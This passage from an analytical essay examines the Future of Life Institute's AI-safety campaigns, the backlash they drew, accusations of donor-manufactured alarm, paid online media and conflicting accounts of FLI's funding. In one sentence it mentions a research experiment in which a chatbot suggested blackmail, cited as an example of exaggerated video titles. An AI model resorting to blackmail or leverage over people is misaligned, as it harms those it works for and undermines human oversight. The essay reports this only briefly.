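FLI could answer that other donors pay for research. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds it on a much larger scale. Donors also spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Some of the people this money trained went to work at AI companies. One more research grant might therefore achieve less than one of the first serious public campaigns. This argument was strong in 2023 but has become weaker as other groups, such as the British nonprofit ControlAI, have started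 similar campaigns.

### Has the backlash come?

If Buterin is right, FLI's campaigns should turn possible allies into opponents. There are some signs of this. Fortune (2025) reported that the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, would help counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field. In her view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She also thinks civil rights get too little attention as a result.

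After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed a book about superintelligence killing everyone. The book is not FLI's, and no public evidence connects FLI to the attack.

Companies that dislike regulation would have organized against it anyway. Politicians who once favored safety rules and turned against them because of the campaigns would be better evidence for Buterin's prediction, but nobody seems to have looked for them systematically. His prediction doesn't fit well with other evidence, because Florida's Republican governor works with FLI and the industry's money appeared to be a liability in the 2026 midterms. The backlash so far has come mainly from companies and the White House, not from voters.

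Buterin's fear of authoritarian solutions has more support. Under Aguirre's plan, whoever controlled the permissions for large computing clusters would have great power over AI. Buterin is also right about exemptions, since the EU AI Act does not cover systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. FLI's campaign on autonomous weapons shows that it has not ignored the danger from governments, but the campaign has not produced binding rules.

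FLI's plans have not included a "good-guy AI company". Anthropic would be the obvious candidate, but FLI promoted a public attack on it eight months after Buterin's post. A prohibition would also apply to every company. Licensing is more likely to have the effect he fears, because a large company can afford audits that a small one cannot, and the maker of an open model cannot control what people do with it after release.

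### The charge of manufactured alarm

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors and concluded that the movement was "top down". As evidence that this money had made Americans distrust AI, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

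Comparing two such different countries cannot show that. Stanford's 2025 AI Index gives the same two figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. If propaganda aimed at Americans explained their distrust, Canadians and the Dutch should have been clearly more optimistic.

Another test of whether donors created the alarm is whether the public shares their fears. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk, which the donors fear, lowest among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same point to Roytburg. This test will be less useful in future, because FLI's advertisements are now about childhood and work.

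FLI does pay people to spread its message. It has funded 30 projects through a digital media program, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The industry's side does the same. A marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI as a threat, on behalf of a group tied to Leading the Future, according to a Wired report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

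Paid content can be accurate, but competition for viewers rewards exaggeration. One of Drew Spartz's videos about AI safety, on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail, did poorly at first. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, it reached 10 million views. FLI is not known to have funded the video, but anyone who pays for online videos faces the same temptation to exaggerate.

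### Whose money is it?

Some critics get FLI's funding wrong. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a summary of a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, lists FLI among the "front groups" of a network centered on Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his Coefficient Giving, and does not mention Buterin.

| Source | Description of FLI's funding | How it fits the accounts |
|---|---|---|
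| Bull Moose Project | Part of a network centered on Moskovitz | Poorly |
| New York Post, quoted by Pixel Envy | A recipient in a $611 million total for candidates and groups | Poorly |
| Weiss-Blatt, reported by Roytburg | Names Buterin as a separate donor to the wider movement | Fairly well |
| InfluenceWatch | $665.8 million from Buterin, plus smaller donors | Well |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave FLI about $1.9 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's profile of FLI. That is roughly 0.3% of the recorded value of Buterin's gift. Coefficient cannot have become a major direct funder recently, because all of FLI's donors outside its own group gave about $770,000 in total from 2022 to 2025. FLI has also made a small grant to Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures.

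The Post's figure also has a problem. Bull Moose Project describes the $611 million as political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats. That would leave about $1.2 million for everyone else, and FLI, as a charity, can't give money to candidates.

A fairer version of the criticism is that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs a network of its own. It reports more than 1,800 donations since its founding, but one gift is many times larger than all the others combined, and five directors control the organization. FLI has also funded several of the groups that sign its statements. Large unions and churches joined without depending on its money, so its funding doesn't fully explain the coalition. The smaller groups will face a harder test when the reserve at the Lightcone Foundation runs down, possibly as early as 2027, and they have to find other donors.
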